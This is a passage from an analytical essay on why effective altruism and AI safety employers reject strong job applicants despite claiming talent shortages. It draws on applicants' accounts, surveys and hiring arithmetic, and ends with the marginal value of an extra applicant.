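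The writer blamed themselves for misjudging the situation, but they had been to several conferences, talked to dozens of people and read most of 80,000 Hours' advice, so they can hardly have been careless. People who knew the movement well were also too optimistic. More than one person seriously encouraged the writer to apply to be Open Philanthropy's chief operating officer, a job that went to someone who had run operations for Hillary Clinton's election campaign. The writer also read too much into personalised invitations to apply. A friend announced something "really close" to a job offer, which turned out to be one of these invitations.

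### Applicants for AI safety jobs

Few of the widely read accounts come from people who wanted technical AI safety research jobs. One exception is Richard Ngo's, which describes a similar false expectation but a happier result. In *Lessons from my time in Effective Altruism* (2021), he recalled reading about the talent gap in AI safety and expecting that it would be very easy to get into the field. He felt disillusioned when people advised him that a PhD would be useful first, though he later thought the advice very reasonable. He had a fairly easy time in the end. After a master's in machine learning, he did an internship at FHI and spent two years as a research engineer on DeepMind's safety team. The job didn't suit him, and he left to do a PhD in philosophy. He thought things had worked out well for him more through luck than through his own decisions.

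A student writing under the pseudonym Ávila described a more typical experience in *On failing to get EA jobs*. They were applying mostly for AI safety jobs and internships, and by April 2024 they had 18 rejections, 12 of them from what they called EA opportunities. Most came in the first round, which surprised them because many of the programmes were meant for people at the start of their careers. One employer told applicants that it could take only 20 out of 600.

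Two months later, Ávila added an update reporting about nine more rejections and three acceptances. This brought the success rate to about one in ten, above the 1% to 6% of applicants that AI safety fellowships commonly accept. An applicant can therefore do better than average and still be rejected 27 times. Readers who saw the post in April, before the update, would have got a much gloomier picture.

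Other people who did well in the field were also rejected early on. *How to be an AI safety research engineer* is by someone who failed to get onto a course run by BlueDot, which trains newcomers to AI safety, and who now helps teach it. Marius Hobbhahn applied for several full-time AI safety positions in 2022, and by the time he wrote *Experiences and learnings from both sides of the AI safety job market* (2023), he was running hiring rounds at Apollo Research, a safety lab.

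People who try to move into AI safety in mid-career seem to have a harder time. *New talent is coming to AI safety* reports interviews with 18 experienced professionals who were trying to enter the field or had recently done so. They had worked for an average of 15 years in technology, law, government, operations and other areas. Thirteen called it the most complicated career change they had made. Seven had come to feel they couldn't keep investing in it, and five had turned to their own projects instead. Three had received career transition grants or paid fellowships. The figures don't separate those who had found work from those still looking, so they don't give a success rate.

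Some obstacles had little to do with ability. A commenter with more than 20 years in public health wrote that several people had told her former government employees were too rigid for AI work. She replied that people in public health constantly have to make decisions with too little information. Another person, with about ten years' experience in product development, heard that they should show initiative by building something, but nobody could tell them what kind of project would count.

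### Time and money

Applicants often spent far more time than employers had asked for. One of Open Philanthropy's work tests in 2018 had no time limit, but came with a note that people had historically spent two to eight hours on it. *After one year of applying for EA jobs* reports that its writer spent 16 hours on the test, and that three other applicants the writer asked had spent 8, 16 and 24. The writer also spent 30 hours on a research proposal for FHI. Among four others who wrote one, the quickest took a day and the slowest several weeks.

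An applicant who knows that the competition is strong has good reason to keep polishing their work, but if everyone does so, nobody's chances improve and everyone loses the time. Muehlhauser, who ran the Open Philanthropy round, replied that the missing time limit was an oversight and that he had now added one. The writer doubted that this would be enough, since some people would secretly go over the limit, and recommended tests with an enforced timer.

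One commenter logged their hours throughout 2018 and spent at least 220 on changing career, about 101 of them on specific applications. The largest single item was a 44-hour work sample for AI Impacts, a small research group, which they made much longer than requested. They did not count another 175 hours of studying machine learning, including a project for an application to OpenAI's fellows programme, because they thought the knowledge would be useful anyway. OpenAI rejected them after more than six months, but they got a place on the FHI scholars programme, which had rejected the writer of the post after 50 hours of work.

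The same commenter had flown from Germany to San Francisco for a conference, partly to get career advice. The trip cost between $1,000 and $5,000, which was 10% to 50% of the savings they could draw on. They could take the risk because they had started with more than $10,000 and could move back in with their parents. They believed that the movement was losing people in less comfortable positions. Another commenter said that an employer who asks for a two-week trial may not realise that some candidates would have to quit their jobs to do it.

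Hiring can still take months. *New talent is coming to AI safety* cites an interview with a senior professional who went through eight stages in eight months for a job managing a small team. It also gives a rough estimate of the time applicants lose. If 500 people each spend four hours applying for one job, the 499 who don't get it spend 1,996 hours in total. Even if nine in ten applications are machine-written and took almost no effort, serious applicants still lose about 200 hours.

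Applying for jobs can also take a long time outside the movement. A commenter on the 2019 post noted that some academics apply for 50 or more professorships, which can easily take over 100 hours. Another had applied to a hedge fund after college and found the process about as long as Open Philanthropy's, except that the hedge fund didn't pay applicants. NatKiilu, an early-career applicant living in Africa, wrote in *Reflections on some experiences in EA* (2024) that she loved work tests and was glad that organisations paid for them, but found it much more stressful to answer questions such as why she wanted the job.

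### Delayed careers

Denise Melchin's *My mistakes on the path to impact* (2020) gives the most detailed account of how the job search can affect a career. She joined the movement in 2012, shortly before starting a mathematics degree in Germany. Until 2015 she was prepared to earn to give, work in advocacy or go into academia. Then people around her began to say that effective altruism was talent-constrained, and she took it for granted that she could work at an EA organisation after her degree.

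She made several decisions on that basis. She stopped trying to get good grades, since she didn't expect to need them, and spent the time volunteering for the movement. She had already dropped her political work because she thought others in the movement saw little value in it. She did not learn to program well enough that it might have led to a well-paid job. Her only internships were unpaid ones at EA organisations.

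In 2018, one applicant applied for about seven research and grantmaking jobs, all at EA organisations, and reached the last stage four times. Open Philanthropy offered her a three-month trial, which she thought would more or less end her search, but it could not provide a visa. She had assumed that other employers would be keen to hire anyone who had got that far, but they were not. She later worked part-time as a research assistant, with no clear route to a permanent job. She started as a data analyst in the British civil service in January 2020, almost three years after graduating. She had been unemployed or underemployed for more than two of those years.

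Melchin held herself mainly responsible. She wrote that seven applications in a year was "way too small a number for anyone who actually wants a job". She also thought she had listened too much to what people in the movement repeated and too little to what 80,000 Hours had written, which included advice to keep options open and have a backup plan. "EA applicant", however, had read most of that advice and still got the wrong impression.

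A reader who replied to Melchin had applied for about 30 jobs in 2019 and got two offers, then applied for about 11 the next year and got four. The reader argued that seven rejections are weak evidence of a person's prospects. Melchin agreed, though she had been rejected only five times, because she had withdrawn from one process and visa rules had stopped another. But following the advice to keep applying takes time, and at Melchin's rate of seven applications a year, someone would need more than four years to make 30.

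Most of the harm to her career came from what she gave up beforehand, especially good grades and marketable skills, and the rejections only exposed it. Counts of hours spent on applications miss this kind of loss. *Rejected from all the “EA” Jobs you applied for?*, posted in September 2025, described the same pattern among people who had gone through fellowships and "rejected other options" before employers turned them down.

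Some people with experience in the movement also struggled to find jobs. In the 2025 discussion *Is EA still ‘talent-constrained’*, Ball mentioned a woman who had spent eight years at a leading EA organisation and was now struggling to find her next job while competing with newcomers. A co-founder of the movement's Belgian branch, who has three PhDs, replied that he had applied for almost 50 positions at 30 organisations in two years without success. He expected to become a high school teacher.

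### Morale and resentment

Many applicants took the rejections as a judgement on their worth. A recent graduate of a leading university commented on *After one year of applying for EA jobs* that making over 20 unsuccessful applications in seven months had worsened their depression and anxiety. The movement had been the biggest thing in their life as a student, and friends had expected them to work in it. The graduate had since stopped thinking of themselves as an effective altruist, which they saw as self-defence.

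Another commenter described a year and a half of severe depression. They came from an ordinary background, and a job at Google seemed about as realistic to them as becoming an astronaut. A job at a friendly nonprofit whose staff shared their values seemed achievable, which made failing much more painful. They thought the movement's reputation for judging people on merit made things worse, because it is easier to shrug off a harsh verdict from someone you don't trust.

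Melchin wrote that she had been so unhappy that she cried every week for over two years, and that her misery ended almost overnight when she started her civil service job. This suggests that much of the damage to morale comes from lacking suitable work, and that a good job outside the movement can repair it.

For *Thank You For Your Time* (2024), Julia Michaels surveyed a larger group of people between August and September 2023 about their experiences looking for high-impact jobs, particularly at EA organisations. She found them through two online EA chat groups, a group run by the career service Successif, and 80,000 Hours' LinkedIn group. She received 91 responses and interviewed 19 of the respondents for about 15 minutes each. Nearly half of those surveyed had less than ten years' experience, which she counted as early career, and about a quarter were mid-career.

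Of the 84 people who described how they felt about the search, 75 (89%) expressed negative feelings such as stress, frustration and hopelessness, and five expressed positive ones. When asked what was holding them back, respondents most often mentioned the need to switch fields (19 mentions), low confidence and similar personal difficulties (15), and competition (13). Immigration problems or perceived discrimination against people from their country or region received 11 mentions.

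The interviews help explain the frustration. Most interviewees complained about a lack of transparency because they could not tell how employers made their decisions, even when the stages were clearly set out. Many had put hours into a test and never learned why they had failed. When employers did give feedback, it was mostly positive and so of little use. Employers may tell candidates they were good enough partly out of kindness, which is a reason for some caution about the late-stage feedback the 2019 writer received. Others were short of money. One said they hadn't had a full-time job for years, and another had no reliable computer and could only apply while at work.

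Michaels had no comparison group, and she suspected that job-hunting is hard on people everywhere. An 89% rate of negative feelings might be normal among people still looking for work. But some of her interviewees complained about things employers could fix, such as inconsistent definitions of "entry level".

Some applicants were disappointed at being rejected and also resented what they had been told beforehand. Ball argued that rejection always hurts, but that people who feel misled may stop taking the movement seriously. She said others in her position had told her privately that they felt this way but did not want to say so in public in case it hurt their chances. Another participant wrote that being told to pursue a high-impact career sometimes felt "a bit like gaslighting".

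People were still making this complaint in February 2026. In *80,000 Hours says we need more people*, Nick (2026) asked why strong candidates struggled to find jobs in causes that advisers called neglected. He argued from conversations and earlier forum posts and gave no record of his own applications, so his post adds little new evidence about how often this happens. One commenter compared the movement to a restaurant that advertises its tacos across the city but runs out after 50 customers. The rest have made the trip for nothing, however good the tacos are. The commenter thought the restaurant could keep advertising if it said how many tacos it had.

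A parent of small children replied that the comparison resonated with them. They had a demanding job, little time for applications and no degree from a top college. When they felt down, the movement seemed to them "not really intended for someone like me". They could accept that employers might find everyone they needed among recent graduates of elite colleges, but wanted somebody to tell them so.

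### Who writes these accounts, and who doesn't

People are more likely to write about a job search while it is going badly. Ávila said they published before hearing back from every employer because a job offer might have taken away their motivation to write. "EA applicant" said they did not know anyone else who had applied for quite as many positions. Their post quickly drew about 100 votes, more than almost anything published on the forum before, and several people wrote privately to report similar experiences. But readers can vote out of sympathy, and nobody counted how many had been through the same thing.

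A survey of current job seekers also overrepresents long searches. Suppose that ten people start looking for work every month, and that five of them find a job within a month while the other five take nine months. At any given time 50 people are looking, and 45 of them are on a long search. A survey would therefore suggest that 90% of searches are long, when only half are. Michaels's sample could have this problem, since she recruited people through groups where job seekers gather. It would also miss people who had given up and left those groups, who may have had the worst experiences.

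Other people keep quiet because they fear the consequences. The 2019 writer used a pseudonym because they did not want future employers outside the movement to find the post, and later removed a CV with their name on it. One person interviewed for *New talent is coming to AI safety* avoided giving employers honest feedback because, in such a small field, the same organisation might later act as a reference. People from poorer countries and people without savings are probably missing from these accounts too, because some of them could never afford to make 20 applications.

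A few well-documented accounts are enough to establish that several strong candidates expected to find work easily and organised their lives around that expectation. They don't show what share of applicants had the same experience, or how these candidates would have fared if nobody had told them about a talent gap.

Successful applicants have written less, but some replied. One commenter on the 2019 post had spent about 70 hours applying for jobs over roughly five months in 2018, and employers had paid them $1,530 for tests. They got a job at the Centre for Effective Altruism, after a separate paid trial there, and an offer from an AI safety research centre at Berkeley. They found none of the processes especially aggravating and thought most of the interviews were useful. Organisations had also passed their name on to one another, and the commenter would not have applied for most of the jobs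 otherwise. The news site Vox, the only employer they tried outside the movement, required the most unpaid work.

A second person, replying to Ávila, had made almost 30 applications after a master's degree before getting an offer from Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving. The job was probably less competitive than some they had missed, and they loved it. Reapplying to the same organisation can also work. A recruiter wrote in *Applying to EA orgs?* in October 2025 that many of the people who started a charity through Ambitious Impact, which trains charity founders, had failed to get into its programme the first time.

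The commenter who got a place at FHI knew at least two impressive people who had applied for many jobs and found nothing. Knowing this made the commenter feel more pressure to do well, because they suspected that the next candidate would have been about as good. It also made them more reluctant to introduce new people to the movement.

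## Why do employers who want staff reject strong applicants?

There are at least five explanations for why employers say they need staff and still turn good people away. *Collection of constraints in EA* (Agarwalla, 2020) gathers posts that blame missing skills, weak personal networks, a lack of vetting and unwillingness to take risks. Others have blamed a shortage of managers, or the appeal of the jobs themselves. Several of these explanations can be true at once, partly because the reasons so many people apply can differ from the reasons employers leave jobs unfilled.

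### Rare profiles

From 2018, 80,000 Hours argued that employers lacked particular skills rather than people in general, and proposed the term "skill bottleneck" for a shortage of people with a specific skill or profile. A bright graduate, for example, can't fill a role that needs someone who has already run a research group. On this view, an employer can reject 200 able applicants and still be short of staff because none of them has the skill it needs.

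Conor Barnes, who manages the 80,000 Hours job board, gave a similar answer in a February 2026 reply to Nick. Barnes wrote that applicants often had great credentials but weren't exactly a fit, and that many roles needed a particular set of skills and "high context", meaning close familiarity with effective altruism or AI safety. For example, a bank's chief operating officer may know far more about budgets than anyone at a small safety lab but not know which of the lab's research projects matters most.

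The most detailed recent account of the missing profiles comes from John Teichman of MATS Research, which runs the MATS fellowship. Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in the last quarter of 2025. Technical employers most wanted what MATS calls "iterators", who can quickly run experiments within someone else's research programme. Demand was also growing for "amplifiers", who manage projects and support other people's research. Most of the technical organisations expected "connectors", who invent new lines of research, to become more valuable within two years.

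Teichman thought the hardest skill to develop might be research taste, the ability to choose promising questions and set priorities without constant guidance. In governance, employers mainly lacked people with both policy knowledge and experience inside government. Many technically strong candidates didn't know which agencies existed or how Congress differed from the executive branch. Much of this knowledge is hard to get from reading, so an applicant who has studied AI policy for a year may still lack what the employer wants.

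Some jobs require skills and experience that are almost impossible to gain outside the companies that hire for them. The leading AI companies employ engineers to build safety measures into their products, for example to reduce harmful answers without making the model worse at coding or following instructions. Teichman reported that nobody can study this work outside those companies, which fill these jobs largely from their existing engineering staff. Even an excellent engineer from outside could therefore have little chance of being hired.

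These findings are Teichman's impressions from interviews, fewer of them in governance than in technical research. MATS trains researchers and asks for donations, so it benefits if people believe the field needs more training. But Teichman's main conclusion, that employers can't absorb the junior researchers already arriving, is more credible because it is awkward for an organisation that trains them.

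The theory of rare profiles doesn't easily explain why employers reject candidates who reached the last stage and heard that they were good enough to hire. It also doesn't explain why employers don't train people who are nearly suitable. One critic quoted in agent18's *An analysis on if EA is Talent constrained* pointed to the many well-published researchers in other fields and asked whether they couldn't catch up on a slightly different subject within a few years.

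Nick also points out, in a reply to Barnes, that an employer with 300 good applicants will naturally choose the one who can start fastest with the least supervision over someone who would be great after a few months of training. High requirements may therefore result from the surplus. An employer with only three applicants might find that it could train a newcomer.

Counting unfilled posts would help distinguish a real shortage from pickiness. An employer that rejects 299 good people and hires the 300th had enough candidates. If it rejects all 300 and leaves the post empty for a year, either it needs a rare profile that none of them had or its standard is too high. The animal advocacy figures on readvertised jobs suggest that some posts stay empty, but nobody seems to have published a similar count for AI safety.

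### Senior and junior posts

On 14 October 2018, a commenter on the follow-up post in which 80,000 Hours explained its survey of employers drew a distinction that resolves much of the paradox. The commenter thought that jobs in organisations focused on the long-term future fell into two broad classes, roughly senior and junior.

For senior posts, employers would take nearly everyone who cleared the bar, but the bar was high even for able people in the movement. Candidates might have to be ready to run a research group or manage operations for a whole organisation. Such people added little to managers' workloads, because they either managed others or needed little training. Many more people could do junior jobs, but someone had to supervise them. Even a senior person who only managed and trained juniors couldn't handle dozens at a time.

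An organisation can want more staff and still reject strong applicants because it has too few people to supervise them. For example, a research lab may have plenty of money, but its senior staff may already supervise as many people as they can. It would like five more senior researchers, each of whom could supervise three juniors. It advertises senior and junior posts, hires every senior candidate who can do the job, and then fills the junior places this creates.

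| | Senior researcher | Junior researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 40 | 200 |
| Applicants who could do the job | 1 | 30 |
| Places | 5 | 3 |
| Hires | 1 | 3 |
| Places still empty | 4 | 0 |
| Suitable applicants rejected | 0 | 27 |

The lab rejects 97.5% of the senior applicants and 98.5% of the junior ones, so the two competitions look similar from outside. But another suitable senior applicant would lead to four more hires, one senior and three junior, while another suitable junior applicant would change only who gets a job. If the lab filled its four empty senior posts, it could hire 12 more juniors, but it would still turn away 15 who could do the work.

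This lab can be desperate for researchers, as its director says, and still reject excellent people, as a junior applicant says. But the director's statement can mislead people who aren't yet qualified for the jobs. The 2018 commenter imagined a 23-year-old management consultant who hears that the movement needs good people for jobs that do more good than consulting. She gives up a promising career and keeps applying without success, because the advice was true of posts she couldn't yet fill.

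Advertised jobs in 2026 fit this division. *AIS Hiring Snapshot* (2026) counted 69 open roles at eight AI safety organisations on 17 June. About 32 (46%) had an explicitly senior title, such as director or chief of staff, and only about four (6%) were open to people early in their careers. A role counted as open to beginners if its title included a word like "junior" or "fellow", or if the advertisement required no more than two years' experience.

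The count excludes the leading AI companies and any organisation whose vacancies software could not read. Employers also fill many posts without advertising them. Still, a new bachelor's graduate who relied on those eight careers pages would have found very little to apply for.

### Managers, hiring slots and trust

In the October 2018 post, 80,000 Hours gave several reasons why organisations can't more quickly expand their capacity to supervise junior staff. Y Combinator, a programme for start-ups, had taught it to "hire slowly", and it had stuck to that advice. As a team grows, it becomes harder to coordinate and has more relationships that can go wrong. Doubling a team from 10 to 20 people raises the number of pairs who might fall out from 45 to 190.

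All the groups in the survey had fewer than 30 staff. A group that small might cap its growth, which limits how many people it can hire each year. A group of 20 with a cap of 25% a year has five places, however many good people apply. It would gain a lot from filling those places with better people, but it wouldn't create a sixth for a candidate who is nearly as good.

Many projects also don't trust new staff with important tasks until they have spent a long time training them, because even someone who usually does well can make a serious mistake through inexperience. One disgruntled employee can demoralise a small team and undo the work of several good recruits. 80,000 Hours added that even in well-run projects, many recruits leave before their work has made up for the resources spent finding and managing them.

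Later evidence supports this explanation. Leaders in the 2019 survey had already complained about a lack of management capacity. Six years later, Teichman's interviewees said that each senior researcher could mentor only a few juniors before mentoring quality fell, even with money to hire more. They therefore looked for people who needed almost no supervision. At a few large organisations, internal headcount rules prevented hiring even when there was clearly room for more people.

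But limited management capacity explains a surplus in a single year better than one that lasts a decade. A group of 20 that grew by a quarter every year from 2018 would have about 119 staff by 2026 and could hire 30 people a year instead of five. Many organisations didn't grow like this, but the field has grown many times over. The surplus can only have lasted this long if the number of suitable applicants grew too, which is likely given the expansion of training programmes. Limited management capacity also can't explain why senior posts stay empty, since experienced recruits would reduce managers' workload.

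In 2018 some readers accepted the explanation but objected to the wording. One pointed out that it would be odd to call an organisation short of funding if it couldn't use more funding, yet advisers called organisations short of talent when they couldn't use the talent available. The reader suggested "hiring bottleneck" or "organizational capacity bottleneck" instead. Either term would have given applicants a better idea of their chances.

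### Should the money go into management?

Barnes made the same point about management in February 2026, saying that a cause may need more people even though its organisations can't yet absorb them. Barnes thought Nick was underestimating how hard coordination is. Nick agreed that growth could be hard, but said that if management was the limit, more effort and money should go into middle managers, training and help for new staff. Nick argued that helping organisations coordinate more people would itself be high-impact work.

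Nick contrasted the movement with technology companies during the COVID pandemic. When demand rose suddenly, many of them hired aggressively and took on people who still needed training. He thought employers did this when they really felt a need was urgent, and that organisations that believed they had only five or ten years to deal with AI should be equally willing to train people who weren't yet a perfect fit.

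The comparison is only partly fair. Many of those technology companies laid off thousands of people in 2022 and 2023, so their hiring was not a model of good judgement. They were also much larger than a small nonprofit, where one bad hire can be a tenth of the staff. Another participant had quoted a Google personnel chief who in 2013 preferred smart, curious recruits to deep experts. A reply pointed out that Google had nearly 50,000 staff at the time and could take more risk with any one of them.

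Nick's main point holds despite these objections. A manager who costs $150,000 a year and can supervise five junior staff on $80,000 each adds $30,000 a year to the cost of each junior. The leaders' median valuation of a recent junior hire in 2018 works out at $150,000 a year on top of the salary. Even if hindsight had inflated that figure to four times its true size, the extra value would be $37,500 a year, which is more than $30,000, so the manager would be worth paying for.

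The calculation assumes that the organisation can find the manager and has useful work for five more juniors. Ula Zarosa, who has worked at several EA organisations, doubted both. In the February discussion she wrote that the movement had little experience in managing people and little expertise in growing organisations. She also warned that a charity that hires people just because they want jobs may spend more than its work is worth.

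Alex Parry thought that employers had partly created the shortage of managers. Drawing on conversations with mid-career professionals, Parry said that many EA organisations gave too much weight to experience inside the movement. Someone with a couple of years in an EA job could be chosen over a person who had held much more responsibility elsewhere. On this account, organisations that say they can't hire juniors because they lack managers are turning away people who have managed teams for years.

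In 2018, 80,000 Hours explained the employers' side. Some organisations hold unusual views about morality or evidence, so they can't rely on common sense to keep a newcomer's decisions consistent with the team's. A manager who doubts that advanced AI is dangerous would probably disagree with a safety lab about which projects to staff and when to publish. This is a good reason to require agreement on the main aims, but a much weaker reason to require previous employment in the movement, since an experienced manager can learn the names and arguments of a small field faster than a recent graduate can gain ten years of management experience.

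Employers have a better case than their critics in a single hiring round, because a lab that can supervise three newcomers shouldn't take 30. But organisations that have complained about this limit since 2018 have had time to train some managers and recruit others from outside, so the critics are more convincing over several years. Any employer that still gives management capacity as the reason for rejections should be able to say what it has done to expand it.

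### Telling good candidates apart

A third explanation is that employers and funders don't have enough time to work out which people and projects are good. Toon Alfrink proposed it in March 2019 in *EA is vetting constrained*, though he was writing mainly about grantmakers. He argued that established organisations had most of the money they needed, while new ones couldn't get funded because too few people were available to vet them. He said he would be very surprised if every established organisation did better work per extra dollar than every new one. He thought that if funders expanded their vetting and backed more organisations, competent people would eventually find jobs at those organisations.

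As evidence, Alfrink cited a grantmaker's written reasons for a payout from EA Funds, which distributes donations on behalf of members. The grantmaker said the recipients were much less short of funding than before, and suggested they spend the money on child care and better electronics. Alfrink took this to mean that the grantmaker didn't know of any good organisations that really needed the money.

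Some grantmakers disagreed with Alfrink in the comments. Claire Zabel of Open Philanthropy thought vetting was close to the problem but not exactly it, because people often came with a vague idea and needed help sharpening it. Denise Melchin, who helped run one of the funds, said it received only about 12 applications per round and lacked mentoring and outreach more than vetting. Alfrink's account fits 2026 better, because Muehlhauser now describes large sums waiting for somebody to check projects.

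A commenter on *Your goal isn't really to get a job*, a post by a career adviser at 80,000 Hours, wrote that employers start with low expectations of applicants and struggle to tell whether someone is excellent. Employers may prefer one person they know to be very good over a group who are probably better but whose skills are hard to verify. If they can't verify anyone's skills, they may hire nobody.

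Suppose an employer has 100 applicants, ten of whom could do the job well. Its work test passes 80% of the suitable people and 20% of the others, which would be quite good for a short test. Eight suitable people and 18 unsuitable ones pass, so a person who passes has only a 31% chance of being suitable. An employer that fears a bad hire might reasonably reject them all.

The employer could add a second test that is just as accurate and independent of the first. On average, 6.4 suitable people and 3.6 unsuitable ones would pass both, so the chance that someone who passes is suitable rises to 64%. But the employer would also reject more than a third of the suitable people, and the process would take everyone longer. An employer that vets carefully can therefore reject strong candidates even when every test is better than guessing.

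Real tests might be more or less accurate than this. A participant in the February 2026 discussion asked how many EA employers had checked whether their measures of candidates predicted anything they cared about. An employer that hasn't checked may put a lot of effort into ranking people on the wrong quality.

Some applicants are particularly hard to assess. *Against job boards* describes a recruiter who needs someone with quantitative and writing skills. Almost every applicant will claim to have written research reports, so the recruiter can reliably screen only for relevant work experience. An applicant who taught themselves statistics and built an audience for careful articles on immigration policy may lose to someone with a more conventional job history.

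Generalists have a similar problem. In a June 2026 comment on *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026* (2026), Ben West, who wanted to hire generalists, doubted the common advice to write in public. He thought applicants should instead show that they had already succeeded at the kind of work they were applying for, but he accepted that this was especially hard for generalists. Someone who kept an office running smoothly has much less to show an employer than a programmer who can share code.

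Employers rely on people they know because formal evidence is so weak. Teichman found that employers were most persuaded by having worked with a candidate or hearing from a trusted colleague who had. Ordinary academic references helped little because, as one interviewee put it, every professor says their students are brilliant. Some employers wanted fellowship mentors to fill in a standard assessment of each fellow's research taste, speed and independence.

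The interviewees disagreed about how long they needed to observe a candidate. Some said a three-month fellowship project was often too short to show whether a researcher could work without close supervision. Others wanted four-week trials, because they could then assess four or five times as many people. A short trial could show who writes good code, but probably not who will choose good research questions a year later.

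Employers could also share what they learn about applicants. A commenter on *New talent is coming to AI safety* suggested joint hiring rounds and lists of candidates who had already qualified. If three labs accepted the same test result, a runner-up at one of them wouldn't have to start again at the other two. This would reduce the work of vetting without lowering standards, although a flawed test would shut good people out of three labs instead of one.

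The difficulty of vetting doesn't explain every rejection. An employer that has watched two people for several months, and would happily employ either, already knows that both are good. If it still hires only one, it must lack either a place for the second or somebody to supervise them.

### Mentors and contacts

Ray Arnold argued in 2019 that the movement was short of personal networks, and has also called mentorship a bottleneck. Besides supervising people, a mentor corrects their misunderstandings, tells them which problems are worth attention and introduces them to others. Arnold estimated that clear career advice usually takes about two years to appear in writing after someone is able to give it, so newcomers without contacts often rely on outdated information about the field. This delay matters because employers' demand for operations staff rose and fell within about two years.

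Contacts also help people whose work is hard to judge from an application. If employers trust references from colleagues most, a newcomer needs to work with one of those colleagues first, and the number of colleagues is limited. In a discussion of *Thank You For Your Time*, one participant suggested that organisations should depend less on networking. Another replied that hiring without networking was fairer and should produce better employees on the whole, but that personal recommendations tended to produce better employees than open applications. The second participant said it seemed wrong that someone might miss out on a job because they couldn't attend a conference.

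A participant in *Is EA still ‘talent-constrained’* asked why an employer should run a full hiring round if people whose judgement it trusts already think someone with relevant experience is very competent. Skipping the round would save time for the employer and for hundreds of applicants who had little chance. It would also make the field even harder to enter for people nobody there knows yet.

Willing mentors don't seem to be scarce, even if good ones are, since MATS has had about twice as many would-be mentors as it used. Advising a fellow for three months is a much smaller commitment than managing an employee for years, so a field can have enough mentors for its fellowships but too few managers for the people who complete them.

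Applicants' contacts explain who gets a job much better than they explain how many jobs there are. If every applicant had an excellent mentor and a glowing reference, a lab with three junior places would still hire three people. Better contacts would increase the number of jobs only if they helped people start new organisations, become managers or fill posts that employers would otherwise leave empty.

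### Jobs that people queue for

The last explanation is that jobs offering meaning, status and like-minded colleagues can attract many applicants even when they pay less than the alternatives. A programmer might be able to earn $150,000 at an ordinary company but be willing to give up $60,000 a year to work on a problem they think could decide humanity's future. They would then prefer a safety job that pays $100,000. If thousands of people feel the same way, employers will have far more applicants than places, and the surplus can last as long as the jobs remain attractive.

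In *Your goal isn't really to get a job*, an adviser described some ambitious young people who seemed to believe that they had to get a job at an EA organisation straight after college or be failures. The adviser wanted them to build rare and valuable skills instead, and to let others know that they had them.

A long queue outside a restaurant can also attract more people, because they often take it as a sign of success. One reply to the comparison with a restaurant that runs out of tacos was that disappointed customers might decide the food must be exciting and come earlier the next day. A low acceptance rate may likewise attract more applicants to a fellowship, since places that are hard to get look impressive on a CV.

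If applicants are partly looking for status, we would expect them to apply mostly to well-known organisations and neglect equally useful jobs elsewhere. In *Is EA still ‘talent-constrained’*, an 80,000 Hours staff member guessed that a great many valuable roles received few or no applications from readers of the movement's forum, even though well-known employers received hundreds. But applicants may not have heard of the other jobs.

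Some applicants clearly had other motives. The applicant who wrote the 2019 post about 20 applications had misjudged demand, and wasn't trying to get a prestigious job whatever it took. Meaning and status also can't explain why senior jobs are empty. If these jobs are so attractive, experienced people should be queuing for them too, unless they lack the right profile or employers fail to recognise it.

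### AI agents and junior researchers

AI agents, which can carry out long programming tasks with little help, may be making it harder for junior researchers to get hired. Some teams at leading AI companies told Teichman that the way they worked had "completely changed" in three years, and that they were moving towards agents that could build entire features of a program by themselves. Much of what junior researchers used to do under supervision is this kind of work.

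Agents help experienced engineers more than junior ones. According to the interviewees, experienced engineers notice when an agent has designed a program badly and tell it what to fix, but junior engineers often accept the result, and someone later has to rewrite it. Giving agents to senior staff may therefore let a lab get more research done without hiring anyone, while giving them to juniors may create more work for the people who check their work.

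The organisations expected to need fewer junior people for routine technical work within two to five years. They expected research taste, judgement and the ability to direct AI systems to matter more. When a reader asked how well MATS's similar report from 2024 had predicted employers' needs, the reply was that MATS hadn't formally checked. According to the same reply, AI companies still wanted iterators, though automation would largely replace iterators' skills within a few years.

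The June 2026 vacancies are consistent with falling demand for juniors, but they don't establish it. *AIS Hiring Snapshot* gives figures for a single day, and employers were already complaining about a lack of supervisors in 2018, long before AI agents could do this work. Separating the effect of agents from the lack of supervisors would require counting junior vacancies at the same organisations over several years.

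If agents do reduce the need for junior staff, adding management capacity may create fewer junior jobs, or none. In the invented lab, each new senior researcher created places for three juniors because the research needed many people. A senior researcher with good agents might want only one junior, or none. Filling all five senior posts would then create at most five junior places instead of 15, and the lab would turn away at least 25 of the 30 suitable juniors.

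That would save money in the short run but could worsen the shortage of senior people later. Today's senior researchers mostly learned to choose good questions by first working on other people's, and nobody has shown that a newcomer can learn this as well by directing agents alone. Teichman recommended training people who could work with increasing independence and eventually mentor others. A lab that needs no junior help this year may still have reason to hire a junior researcher if it expects to need another senior one in 2031.

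## Should more people be urged to apply?

An employer with one vacancy gains if the best of 200 candidates is better than the best of 100. Handling the second hundred applications takes some staff time, but the applicants themselves put in most of the hours, and nearly all of them get nothing in return. So an employer can have good reason to want more applications even when the extra ones do more harm than good overall.

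Applicants as a group gain nothing from the extra competition, because the job still goes to one person. If 100 equally good people want a job and one more applies, the chance for each of the original 100 falls from 1% to 0.99%. Their combined loss equals the newcomer's chance of getting the job.

### What the 101st applicant adds

If ability at a job follows a normal distribution, as height roughly does, most people are near the average and nobody is ten times better than anyone else. The best of 100 random applicants will on average be about 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 200 about 2.75. Doubling the number of applicants therefore improves the hire by about a quarter of a standard deviation.

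A 101st applicant changes the result only by being the best of the 101, which has a 1 in 101 chance of happening. The employer then gets this person instead of the runner-up. The top two of 101 differ by about 0.36 standard deviations on average, so the extra applicant adds

0.36 ÷ 101 ≈ 0.0036 standard deviations.

The same rule holds for any distribution, as long as the newcomer comes from the same pool as everyone else. An extra applicant is worth the gap between the best two candidates divided by the number of applicants, so another applicant adds little when the second-best candidate is nearly as good as the best.

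If each standard deviation is worth $100,000, an invented figure, the 101st applicant is worth about $360 to an employer that always picks the best person, which no employer can do. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, compared how well selection methods predict job performance, where 0 means not at all and 1 means perfectly. Structured interviews scored 0.42 on average, work samples 0.33 and unstructured interviews 0.19. Combinations of several methods averaged 0.47. The employer's expected gain falls in proportion to these scores, to about $170 with a good combination of methods and $70 with an unstructured interview.

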